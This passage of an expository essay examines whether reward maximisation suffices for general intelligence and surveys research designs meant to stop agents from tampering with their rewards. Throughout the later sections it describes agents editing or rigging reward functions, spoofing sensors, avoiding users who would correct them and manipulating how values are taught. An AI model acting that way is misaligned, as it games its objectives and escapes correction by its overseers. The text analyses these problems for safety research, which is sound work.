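(Proponents reverse the signs and minimise the result, which they call expected free energy.) The second part is how much the agent expects to learn. If someone makes all observations equally preferred, the first part becomes the same for every plan of a given length, but the agent still ranks plans by how much it expects to learn from them. It would explore the office until it had nothing left to learn, at which point its plans would tie. A pure reinforcement learner with a constant reward would have no reason to explore.

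A critic can fairly answer that reinforcement learners often receive a bonus for exploring on top of their ordinary reward, and that the formula above is just such a sum. This answer makes the two theories look more alike, but it also means accepting that something other than the original reward is guiding the agent's plans.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* mentions a related approach that is harder to turn into reward by changing the notation. Danijar Hafner and colleagues, building on Friston's ideas, define a task by a target distribution, which the agent tries to make outcomes match as closely as possible. Suppose the target is for a robot to end half of all mornings in the kitchen and half in the canteen. If the rewards are the logarithms of the target probabilities, the reward is log 0.5 in either room, so a robot that always goes to the kitchen does as well as one that divides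 its mornings equally. But by the usual measure of distance between distributions, the robot that always goes to the kitchen is 0.69 from the target, while the other matches it exactly. This goal violates independence, because a gamble between two equally good options is better than either of them. To get the same behaviour from an ordinary reward, the designer would have to make the reward depend on where the robot had gone on earlier mornings.

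## Whether reward is enough for general intelligence

Reward might make an agent intelligent even if the agent can later plan without it. The Sokoban networks are a small example: they learned to plan from reward and kept planning after the reward stopped. So whether reward can produce general intelligence is a separate question from whether planning needs a reward gradient.

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at DeepMind, makes the best-known case that reward is enough for general intelligence. Sutton's earlier reward hypothesis was about expressing goals as rewards, while the 2021 paper is about the abilities an agent would develop by pursuing a single reward.

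### From one reward to many abilities

Researchers have often treated each mental ability as a separate problem with its own goal, such as labelling objects for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues proposed that a single reward could account for all of them. In their main example, a squirrel is rewarded only for being less hungry. To do well in a real wood, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them, so none of these abilities needs a separate reward.

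The argument has three steps:

1. An agent's goal is to maximise its total reward.
2. In a rich environment, maximising even a simple reward takes perception, memory, social skill and many other abilities.
3. An agent that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore have those abilities.

"Reward is enough" argues that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". It claims that abilities can arise without being specified in the reward, and that the choice of reward probably matters little. For example, an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects might study tides, quarry stone and found a company to collect more. The paper sets aside the trivial case in which a designer rewards the desired behaviour directly, such as by giving a point for every grammatical sentence.

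Step 3 assumes that there is no easier way to get the reward. Silver and colleagues also give the example of a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, and so learns to predict mess from conversation and to encourage children to make less of it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the robot could instead keep the kitchen clean permanently by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. This is a serious objection to building the robot, but it doesn't show that the robot would lack intelligence, because the plan would take a good deal of perception and foresight. The cup robot with a photograph under its camera is a better counterexample, because it gets the maximum reward with almost no ability. Silver and colleagues could answer that such a trick is hard to find and defend in the real world. That may be true where people are watching, but it depends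 on the environment and doesn't follow from their argument.

### The conjecture about learning

The claim so far is about the problem that intelligence solves, and it holds for any agent that solves it well, whether evolved, hand-built or trained. Silver and colleagues also propose a solution. They conjecture that a powerful agent that learns by trial and error to maximise reward would develop general intelligence in a rich enough environment. They reason that if the agent can keep improving its total reward, it must eventually acquire whatever abilities the environment repeatedly requires. They give no guarantee of how much experience this would take, and they accept that people could construct environments in which learning fails.

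One can accept the hypothesis and reject the conjecture. For example, a squirrel might be well described as minimising hunger even if it inherited most of its skill and learned very little.

"Reward is enough" allows an agent to start with some knowledge. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has learned about lions, so it needs innate knowledge, which evolution supplies to animals and designers supply to machines. Silver and colleagues think that no agent has room for all the knowledge it might need. A human baby, for example, can't be born ready for both polar bears and lions. They therefore think that learning matters more as environments get richer.

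They also say that in a long or endless stream of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible". AlphaZero can learn with a reward of 0 until a game ends because its games are short and it can always play another. An agent with a single endless life needs some sign of progress along the way, which a counter stuck at 100 would not provide.

### Evolution or a lifetime

In the essay *Reward Is Not Enough*, Steven Byrnes objects that the paper doesn't distinguish between two processes that might be maximising reward. If evolution is the learner and the number of surviving descendants is the reward, then reward is clearly enough for perception and language, since evolution produced them. If the learner is one animal's brain and the reward is a signal inside it, Byrnes thinks the claim is mostly false. Early sensory processing seems to learn by predicting what comes next,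 without using reward directly. Some brain circuits are fixed at birth, and others have their own training signals. A songbird, for example, seems to use one signal to improve its song and another to decide how long to practise.

The same choice arises for machines. A developer could use reward only in an outer loop, to select among whole systems as evolution does, or could build a system that learns from reward as it runs. Byrnes considers the claim that reward is enough trivially true of the outer loop, since evolution produced humans that way. But he considers it wrong about the running system, which would also need parts that learn in other ways.

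He expects others to reply that a system with many parts is still just a more sophisticated reinforcement learner. The paper supports this reply more than he acknowledges. Silver and colleagues say that an effective agent may learn from signals besides reward, including predictions of what it will observe. They also mention both processes he describes, saying that evolution might explain a baby's brain and that trial-and-error learning from an internal reward might explain how it becomes an adult's.

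However, this reply defends only the claim that reward is enough as a goal, which the other kinds of learning serve. It gives up the claim that reward is enough as a training signal. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) had already argued that perception must be learned from something other than reward, and that children's mastery of complicated grammar supports the same conclusion. Someone who accepts this can still hold the hypothesis, but it then means only that reward is enough when combined with whatever else turns out to be necessary.

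Even the interpretation that Byrnes calls trivial leaves open whether a computer could produce general intelligence through selection in a reasonable time. We know only that evolution did so on one planet over a few billion years.

### Whether the explanation is circular

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, argues that the paper explains nothing, because it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success at goals by reward, and then attributes intelligence to maximising reward. He compares this to the doctor in Molière who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

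"Reward Is Enough" predicts particular abilities, so its claim isn't simply true by definition, as it would be if the paper were only about intelligence in general. For example, no definition settles whether an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would learn to talk. But the prediction would be hard to refute. If the agent never learned to talk, a defender could answer that its environment wasn't rich enough or its learning algorithm wasn't good enough, and the paper gives no independent measure of either.

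Roitblat also points out that reward can only select from behaviour that already occurs. A mouse thrown into a cave won't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however useful that would be. This is right about an agent's basic actions, but an agent can combine those actions into new sequences. The robot in the ten-cell corridor could move only left or right, yet it had 512 possible plans. Learning by reward can produce a sequence that no designer wrote down, provided that parts of it are rewarded along the way or the agent performs the whole sequence by chance.

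Roitblat's last point is about AlphaZero. Its developers gave it the rules, a search procedure, a board as input and a list of legal moves as output, though they described it as starting from a blank slate. It never had to discover that it was playing a game or which actions counted as moves. A reader replied under the article that the DeepMind researchers don't claim brains are blank at birth. MuZero later learned its own model of the rules, which removes part of the objection. But people still designed the search and chose the form of the problem, which Roitblat considers the hardest part of intelligence.

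### How much the other machinery does

In the earlier *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, Richard Loosemore goes further, arguing that reinforcement learning has already failed as a theory of psychology. The behaviourists of the 1930s tried to explain behaviour by links between stimuli, actions and rewards. This worked for a rat pressing a lever, but it implied that a student solving an equation had once tried the same step by chance and found it rewarding. So the behaviourists added memory, review of past actions and other mechanisms. By the 1960s, Loosemore says, psychologists could see that these additions, rather than the reward, explained the behaviour, and they stopped mentioning the reward.

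A commenter objected that Sutton and Barto's textbook defines reinforcement learning by the problem, so any method that solves the problem counts, however much thinking it involves. Loosemore replied that once the machinery is complex enough, it makes no sense to base the final decision on a single number, because that would discard all the subtlety of the analysis. He claimed that systems built this way stop working when their other parts become clever.

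AlphaZero and MuZero are counterexamples to that last claim. Their search and networks are elaborate, but they learned from one number at the end of each game, and they play better than any human. Loosemore also expected the computation needed for reinforcement learning to grow so fast that cooking a meal would take all the computers in the local cluster of galaxies. Another commenter replied that choosing the action with the highest predicted reward doesn't itself take much computation, and that the amount needed depends on how the agent makes its predictions.

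Loosemore's point about explanation is stronger. Knowing that the student was seeking reward hardly helps us understand how she solves the equation, whereas knowing what she knows and how she reasons does help. Silver and colleagues could agree, because they want reward to explain why an ability exists. The danger of being eaten explains why an animal can tell crocodiles from logs, but not how its eyes and brain do it.

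*Reward is enough* mentions behaviourism only briefly, saying that a reinforcement learner differs from the behaviourists' picture because it can build and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that even the most radical behaviourists accepted internal states but thought them secondary to an organism's history. He regards the paper as a narrower version of their theory. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same criticism, adding that reinforcement learning leaves out internal representation as an object of study. This is true of the formal problem, which describes an agent only by the observations it receives and the actions it takes, but some of the agents built to solve that problem contain models of the world and plans that researchers can read and alter.

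Glukhov makes a testable prediction that no agent trained on a single reward could recreate block codes, which modern devices use to protect messages from errors. A block code adds a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can repair damage efficiently. Glukhov says that gradual optimisation could arrive at the simplest protection, sending a message several times, but that block codes are inventions. Later in 2022, DeepMind published AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero rewarded for multiplying grids of numbers in as few steps as possible. In arithmetic with only 0 and 1, it multiplied four-by-four grids with 47 multiplications, where the best known method had needed 49 for half a century. Most mathematicians would call this result an invention, although it isn't a block code and people had turned the problem into a game for AlphaTensor.

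### One number or several

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept much of the hypothesis but not the assumption that reward is a single number. Silver and colleagues say that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues object that a weighted sum can't reach every reasonable compromise between objectives.

Suppose the cup robot has three plans, which score 10 for cups and 0 for safety, 0 for cups and 10 for safety, and 4 for each. Someone who cares about both might well want the third. But if the designer combines the scores using weights that add up to 1, the third plan always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third. The designer can still use a single number to select it with a different formula, such as the lower of the two scores. Vamplew and colleagues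 also mention strict priorities, under which any gain in safety outweighs any number of cups. No single number can represent these priorities when both quantities vary continuously. If safety comes in whole points and the robot can carry at most five cups, they can be represented by ten times the safety score plus the number of cups.

The practical argument for keeping rewards separate is stronger. An agent that learns about cups and safety separately can change its behaviour at once when its owner's priorities change. An agent that has only seen the total reward must learn again, because it can't tell how much came from each. Animals seem to keep such signals separate. For example, they respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours before eating.

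A defender can answer that evolution had one objective, reproduction, and produced animals with many, so an artificial agent maximising one reward might also develop several internal ones. Vamplew and colleagues grant this possibility. They think building in the objectives is more practical than waiting for an agent to restructure itself, and safer, since an agent with separate objectives can report which trade-off it made. The remaining disagreement is mainly about engineering. The possibility of several internal rewards also matters for the argument about planning, because an agent that had them could still rank plans if one of the rewards were the same for every plan.

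### Learning from scratch

In 2021, the best evidence for the conjecture was AlphaZero, a system from 2017. Earlier Go programmers had worked on openings, shapes, tactics and endgames separately, and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned all of them from one reward for winning, and found openings that no human had played. The same method then produced quite different skills in chess. Silver and colleagues admit that Go and chess are far narrower than the world people and animals live in.

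Board games are also unusually easy for an untrained program to start learning. When two copies of a program play each other at random, one of them still wins, so the luckier copy gets a higher reward even in the first game. Both copies improve at the same rate, so wins and losses stay balanced. Few tasks outside games have these properties. A program that answers a maths problem by typing random characters will be wrong essentially every time, and if every answer scores 0, it has nothing to learn from.

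Language models get round this by learning to predict human text before they receive any reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-known example. Its researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages and e-books. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, and nobody showed the model how to reason. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, and produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

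The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The first version of the report gave 71.0%, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes. When the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question, the score was 86.7%. The model's answers became much longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. At one stage it suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often.

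DeepSeek calls this "pure reinforcement learning", a third use of the word "pure". Here it means only that the researchers skipped the usual stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which a model imitates worked examples. The pretraining data already contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the report, pretraining on this data enables the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out and strengthen the good ones.

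This head start matters because training can reinforce a correct answer only when the model produces one. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 93% of the time. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, only one group in 62,500 contains a success.

The method also needs a reliable way to score answers. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning, because models learn to exploit such judges during long training. For writing and other tasks without clear answers, the researchers used human examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and they call the wider use of pure reinforcement learning on such tasks an open problem. So DeepSeek-R1-Zero is good evidence that reward can greatly improve a model already trained on a large amount of text, but it can't show that reward would have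 been enough without that earlier training.

### New abilities or better odds

Researchers also dispute whether the training taught such models anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each up to hundreds of attempts at every problem. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

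For example, suppose the original model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to 0. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 3% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the original model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%. The trained model can't do better than 50%, because it never solves B.

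In one comparison between two models with 32 billion parameters, the original model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained one after 128 attempts. In another, training raised the success rate on single attempts from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. To check whether the original models were just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved. On 24 of 25 such problems from a school-level set, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid steps. They also found that the original model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

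Researchers have concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and somewhat narrower. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, did let models solve new problems. DeepSeek's own comparison also favored distillation. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that a distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME, while one trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

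*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supports this view. It found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already stops and reconsiders before any reinforcement learning. It also traced some of the growth in answer length to a quirk in the training formula that encourages long wrong answers, so longer answers aren't always a sign of better reasoning.

Others read the evidence differently. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), published a month before Yue and colleagues' paper, reports that this kind of training brings genuine improvement and is "not merely reranking". Yue and colleagues ran many of their tests on models from that project, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as improvement. In May 2025, researchers at Nvidia reported that a small model trained for much longer, on a wider range of puzzles, could solve some that the original model could not, no matter how many times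 it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum, which sets the order in which a model is given problems.

Yue and colleagues had allowed for this. They suggest that the limit may come from poor exploration, or from training on single answers without repeated interaction with an environment, and they don't claim to know what larger-scale training would do. Their measure also favours the original models by giving credit for being right once in 256 attempts, which is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. For most purposes, a model that is usually right first time has gained a real ability. For the conjecture, however, the important question is where the solutions come from. If they come mostly from human text, reward selects among them much as Roitblat described.

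### Rewards that carry no information

Stranger evidence arrived in mid-2025, when Rulin Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on a standard set of 500 maths problems:

| What earned reward in training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
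| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: rewards at random | 21.4 |
| An answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards, like constant ones, should give training no consistent direction. Shao and colleagues traced the gain to clipping, a part of the training formula that limits how far each update can move the model. Clipping tended to strengthen whatever the model already did most. This model often reasons by writing computer code, which it can't run, and it does better when it reasons that way. Training raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%, even with random rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families, which don't tend to reason in code, often didn't improve.

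Another reason for caution is that the same Qwen model may have already seen the test questions. When Mingqi Wu and colleagues later gave it the first 60% of each question, it completed the rest word for word in more than half of cases. They then wrote new arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in its training data, and on these only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

Given the two studies, an improvement after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the model learned from the reward. To show that it did, an experiment needs a comparison with random rewards, a test the model can't have memorised, and preferably more than one family of models. Many early papers on reasoning relied on Qwen models and had none of these checks. Correct rewards still did best in both studies, so the results don't show that reward never matters.

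### Reward from the start

If pretraining on text limits what reward can do later, one response is to use reward much earlier, as Seungwook Han and colleagues argued in 2025. They gave leading language models programming tasks in deliberately awkward languages such as Befunge, whose programs run in all directions across a grid. The models did badly, though the tasks would have been easy in a common language. Han and colleagues infer that predicting text ties a model's reasoning to its particular training material. They also point to Go, where AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had begun by imitating human games.

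One proposal is to train a model to reason by reward from the beginning, using artificial tasks that get harder as it improves. The first tasks would be simple enough for an untrained model to solve sometimes by luck, which addresses the problem that random attempts at hard tasks almost never earn a reward. The model would look up facts in a separate memory. But the experiment with awkward languages tested models trained in the usual way, so it shows a weakness in those models and does not show that pretraining with reward would fix it. It is also unclear whether reasoning learned on artificial puzzles would carry over to law or medicine, where much of the difficulty lies in the facts.

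Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in their April 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argue that learning from human text is approaching its limits, because a model that imitates people can't easily discover what people don't know. They say future agents should learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measured consequences instead of a person's opinion of an answer. A fitness agent's reward, for example, might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. In an interview that September, Sutton said that predicting the next word isn't a real goal, because it doesn't involve changing anything in the world.

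The essay proposes a less pure form of reinforcement learning than the 2021 paper. It proposes a learned program that would combine many measurements into one reward and adjust the mixture when the user was dissatisfied. This partly meets Vamplew and colleagues' demand for priorities that can change, although the agent would still receive a single number. It also brings back a human judge, who decides what the reward should measure. The essay's leading example, DeepMind's theorem-proving program AlphaProof, started with about a hundred thousand proofs written by people, then generated about a hundred million through its own practice.

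## Designs proposed in place of the pure reward maximiser

Silver and Sutton proposed an adjustable reward in 2025, but a capable agent would still have a reason to tamper with whatever computes it. Other researchers have looked for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering. Most of these agents still search through imagined futures but score them differently.

### Learning what to value

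A participant in the 2014 thread suggested Daniel Dewey's value learners, which Dewey had proposed in 2011. A value learner starts with many candidate utility functions, each of which gives a score to any complete history of actions and observations. It also has a fixed rule for how strongly a history supports each candidate. It scores an action by

Σ P(h | action) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)],

where the outer sum runs over the histories h that might follow and the inner one over the utility functions U. The weight on each utility function depends on the whole of h, including evidence the agent hasn't seen yet.

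The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains why this matters with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can check which before delivering. If a correct delivery is worth 1 and checking subtracts 0.1, a drone that scored every plan with its present mixture of utility functions would give either destination 0.5 and checking first 0.4. A value learner uses the weights it will have after checking, so it gives checking first 0.9.

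Before the drone checks, home and work are exactly tied, but it still has a best plan because it expects to learn something that will break the tie. A pure reinforcement learner that knows its counter has permanently jammed doesn't expect to learn anything that would break a tie between its options.

A value learner has no reward channel to cut. If it stops receiving evidence, it plans with the probabilities it already has. It also gains nothing by overwriting its own memory, because the rule in the formula determines which utility functions a history supports, regardless of what the memory later contains. False evidence can still mislead it if the rule treats that evidence as accurate.

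No computer can consider every possible history, so anyone building this design would have to approximate it, and *Value learners & wireheading* argues that simple approximations go wrong. An agent that looks only N steps ahead would like its next self to look N − 1 steps ahead, and the one after that N − 2, so that they all work towards the same end date. It therefore has a reason to damage its own foresight. The post's discussion compares this to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due just after them. In two years he will start worrying about the debt, so his best plan includes some way of stopping himself from worrying.

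People are another weak point if they supply the evidence about what to value. The post suggests imagining a button that rewrites human brains and asking whether the agent would expect to gain by pressing it. One remedy is for the agent to predict its own value updates with a model that assumes its actions don't affect those updates. The model would be false, but an agent that planned with it would expect no gain from pressing the button.

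### Preferences about a learned model

The previous designs for goals left open how a designer could attach a preference to something in a model that the agent has yet to learn. Bill Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, suggested writing a specification in advance, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent spends a training period learning a model of its environment, then looks for whatever in the model matches the specification. From then on, it scores a history h by

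u(h) = Σ P(z | h, model) × u(h, z),

where z is a possible state of the modelled world, including parts the agent can't see. Hibbard thinks people do something similar when they learn about the world and then attach motives to parts of what they have learned, such as their mothers.

His worked example has three switches, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. Switch s comes on if exactly one of r and v was on, but does the opposite one time in a hundred. The agent sees s and v, and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses r. It also has a delusion box that can replace what it sees.

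While it watches, the agent can always predict r correctly, because r is what s was one step earlier. If it uses the box, it has to predict s instead, and the occasional surprises build up until its guesses are no better than coin tosses, worth 0.5 each. Hibbard proved that an agent that has learned the correct model does not use the box. Ring and Orseau's goal seeker used its box because its goal was about observations, whereas here observations are useful only for what they reveal about r.

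If somebody covers this agent's camera, the agent loses information but keeps its preferences, so it has a reason to uncover the lens. The weak point is the link between the specification and the model, because the specification may match nothing in the model, or several things. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) adds that more learning can break a link that used to work. One version of a model might store 90% confidence that a room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and the next might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the utility function uses the first number, the agent's preference would then reverse even though the room had not changed. An agent that foresaw this might resist improvements to its own model.

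Hibbard answers the general complaint by arguing that every design has to assume something about the world. A reinforcement learner assumes that its environment will accurately indicate what it should do, which he considers a substantial assumption.

### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues also analyse a design that keeps the reward function but changes which version of it the agent uses. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any of their own code. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, an agent stayed off the rock tile if it scored the future with its current function. A current-reward-function agent always does this, while an ordinary reward maximiser uses whichever function will be in force at each step:

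- ordinary agent: R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …
- current-reward-function agent: R_now(s₁) + R_now(s₂) + R_now(s₃) + …

Suppose the cup robot can spend the morning either fetching five cups or editing its reward function to return a million points whatever happens.

| Plan | Result | Score by the function in force afterwards | Score by today's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the cups | Five cups on the tray | 5 | 5 |
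| Edit the function | No cups | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The ordinary agent edits its reward function, while the other agent fetches the cups, even though nobody has hidden the function from it. Lenat reportedly did hide EURISKO's function from the program. Everitt and colleagues expect a capable enough agent to get round most defences of that kind, so they would rather remove its motive for making the edit.

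Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tried this in a small grid based on a puzzle game in which players push words around to change the rules. The user wanted diamonds, but there were more rocks. An ordinary learner pushed the word "reward" so that rocks counted, then collected them. The current-reward-function agent earned less reward but was much better at collecting diamonds. It had learned a separate value function for each kind of object and used the one that matched the current rule. The method requires an agent that can calculate the reward for situations it only imagines. The researchers expect most model-based agents to be fairly easy to convert, and model-free ones to be harder.

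Cutting the camera cable doesn't impair such an agent's ability to rank plans, as long as it can still consult the reward function. The design gives the agent no motive to flatten its own reward, but it doesn't stop anyone else from doing so. If somebody else makes the MAXINT edit, the constant function becomes the current one at the next step, and plans of equal length tie.

The agent's assumptions about its future choices determine whether it tries to protect its reward function. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, the function mistakenly rewards gathering rocks, and a user will correct it if the agent passes by. An agent that expects its later self to obey the corrected function will avoid the user and keep gathering rocks. An agent that plans as though it will always have its present function has no reason to avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds once the correction is made.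 This second agent accepts correction, but it also won't guard against accidental changes. It may waste effort too, for example by carrying rocks into the goal area and later clearing them out.

These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

Current-reward-function agents can still tamper with the function's inputs. Photographs of five cups placed under the camera still score 5 under the current function. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving. They suggest combining the design with Hibbard's, so that the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings. That works only if the reward function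 can interpret those beliefs correctly. Alternatively, a reward function could check the agent's entire record of actions and observations. In principle it could reward only the exact moves that complete the task, but programming those moves directly would usually be easier.

### Steering the lessons

An agent that acts while people are still teaching it its reward function may be able to influence what they teach. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compare this to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker is easier and yields a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor yields 1. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the highest final reward will ask the mother.

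The child will ask the mother even if this loses a point under both goals, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1. Yet asking the father would have been better under either goal alone. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward function it should expect to end up with. They proved that any riggable process can produce such a self-defeating choice if the reward functions are suitably relabelled.

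In one experiment, Q-learning agents moved around a grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope, with a penalty of 0.1 per move. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". Until the agent asked, the learning process gave each career a weight of one half, so going straight to the money had a value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The agent learned to do that and never ask. Under the correct reward function it received −0.1, when it could have received 0.9. In another version, the mother was certain to say "banker", but the agent made a pointless detour to hear her say it before going back for the money, because the learning process counted only answers the agent had heard.

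An agent can also manipulate a process whose average outcome it can't change. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, but after the swap the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

Armstrong and colleagues propose making the reward function depend on something the agent can't affect. They imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour, but the agent could write the note itself. If the instruction refers instead to what the person would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by forging the note. If the note never arrives, the agent can still plan using its best estimate of what the person would have written.

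This design requires people to settle the learning process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, earlier described an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem differently. It receives compensation for any change to its values, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing one.

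An agent can also treat the intended reward as a fact about people that it never observes, and their behaviour as evidence of it. Everitt and colleagues show that, under suitable assumptions, such an agent's only incentive to influence this evidence is to make it more informative. The agent could still use unpleasant methods to do this, such as interrogating the user by force. The designer must also specify how people's behaviour relates to what they want, because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn this relationship from its data.

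### Rewards that take an experiment to find out

Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* is about agents that can't see their reward as it happens but can estimate it by taking some action. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight can tell the two metals apart but doesn't know which is heavier. Until it weighs a ball, it doesn't know how well it is doing, even though it can see everything in the room.

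An agent can ruin what it wants by checking on it. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips and has a closed box full of scrap metal and machinery, which it controls with levers. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this sets the machinery moving wildly and ruins anything made in the box. To have paperclips in the box, the agent must keep the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it has learned from earlier looks.

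An agent cannot learn from experience that one situation is better than another if the two would look identical for ever, whatever it did. Kosoy therefore considers only rewards that depend on what the agent could observe from a situation onwards. She proved that for every such reward function, there is an experiment whose average result equals the reward at the moment the experiment began.

An agent with no reward channel to jam can keep sorting by what it has already learned if it loses its scales. But it can still tamper with them. If its reward is defined as the average result of weighing a ball on a particular set of scales, rigging those scales raises the reward. To rule that out, the experiment that defines the reward would have to include checking the scales.

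Death causes a separate difficulty. A bodyguard robot might need to block a bullet with its own body. If it observes nothing after it is destroyed, every way of being destroyed looks the same to it, so the reward must be the same whether or not the person it was guarding survives. Allowing rewards that the agent could never observe would solve this, but Kosoy's guarantee that the agent can learn to do well would no longer hold.

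### A part that only predicts

All these agents need good predictions, and training an agent to get more reward can make its predictions worse. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski approaches this by asking how a learning agent knows which way to change. Learning to predict is straightforward because the agent sees what happened and can move its prediction towards that. When it acts, it doesn't see what would have happened if it had acted differently, and it may not know which of its earlier actions caused the result. For example, a company that made $100,000 this quarter can't tell from that figure alone whether its chief executive deserves a bonus.

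Demski calls this the "gradient gap", meaning the learning gradient. The usual way to close it, used in actor-critic methods, is to train one part of the agent to predict how much reward is coming, then adjust the part that acts so that the predicted total rises. The predicting part has to learn from accuracy alone, because if it learned from reward, it could make the agent seem successful by predicting high reward.

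Because the agent learns to predict separately from learning what is valuable, cutting the reward cable damages only its estimates of value. These stay as they were, or flatten if the program records a constant reward. The predicting part can still learn from everything else the agent observes, so the agent's knowledge of the building keeps improving.

Demski isn't satisfied with this arrangement. A sensible agent would focus on predicting what matters to it and use less computing power on the rest, but letting its goals influence its predictions risks corrupting them. He also worries that an agent with one set of goals might try to escape from a part that serves different goals, and so destroy what made it effective. He acknowledges that policy-gradient methods may work without the split, but their updates are much noisier and they seem to need the same situations to recur. He calls the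 essay's status "slightly crazy" and offers its more general claims as conjectures.

### The spider and the songbird

Byrnes illustrates what could go wrong without Demski's split by imagining a camper, Ned, whose whole brain adjusts after any bad experience to make that experience less likely. Ned wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping, which is reasonable. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to recognise a moving black shape as a spider.

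His songbird example shows why even the parts that do learn from reward may need different rewards. If good singing is rewarding, a bird that sings badly finds practice unrewarding when it needs practice most. Making practice more rewarding the worse the bird sings would teach it to sing badly. Rewarding improvement doesn't work either, since a slow learner would get little reward from practice it badly needs. Birds seem to avoid the problem by sending separate signals for singing and practice to different parts of the brain.

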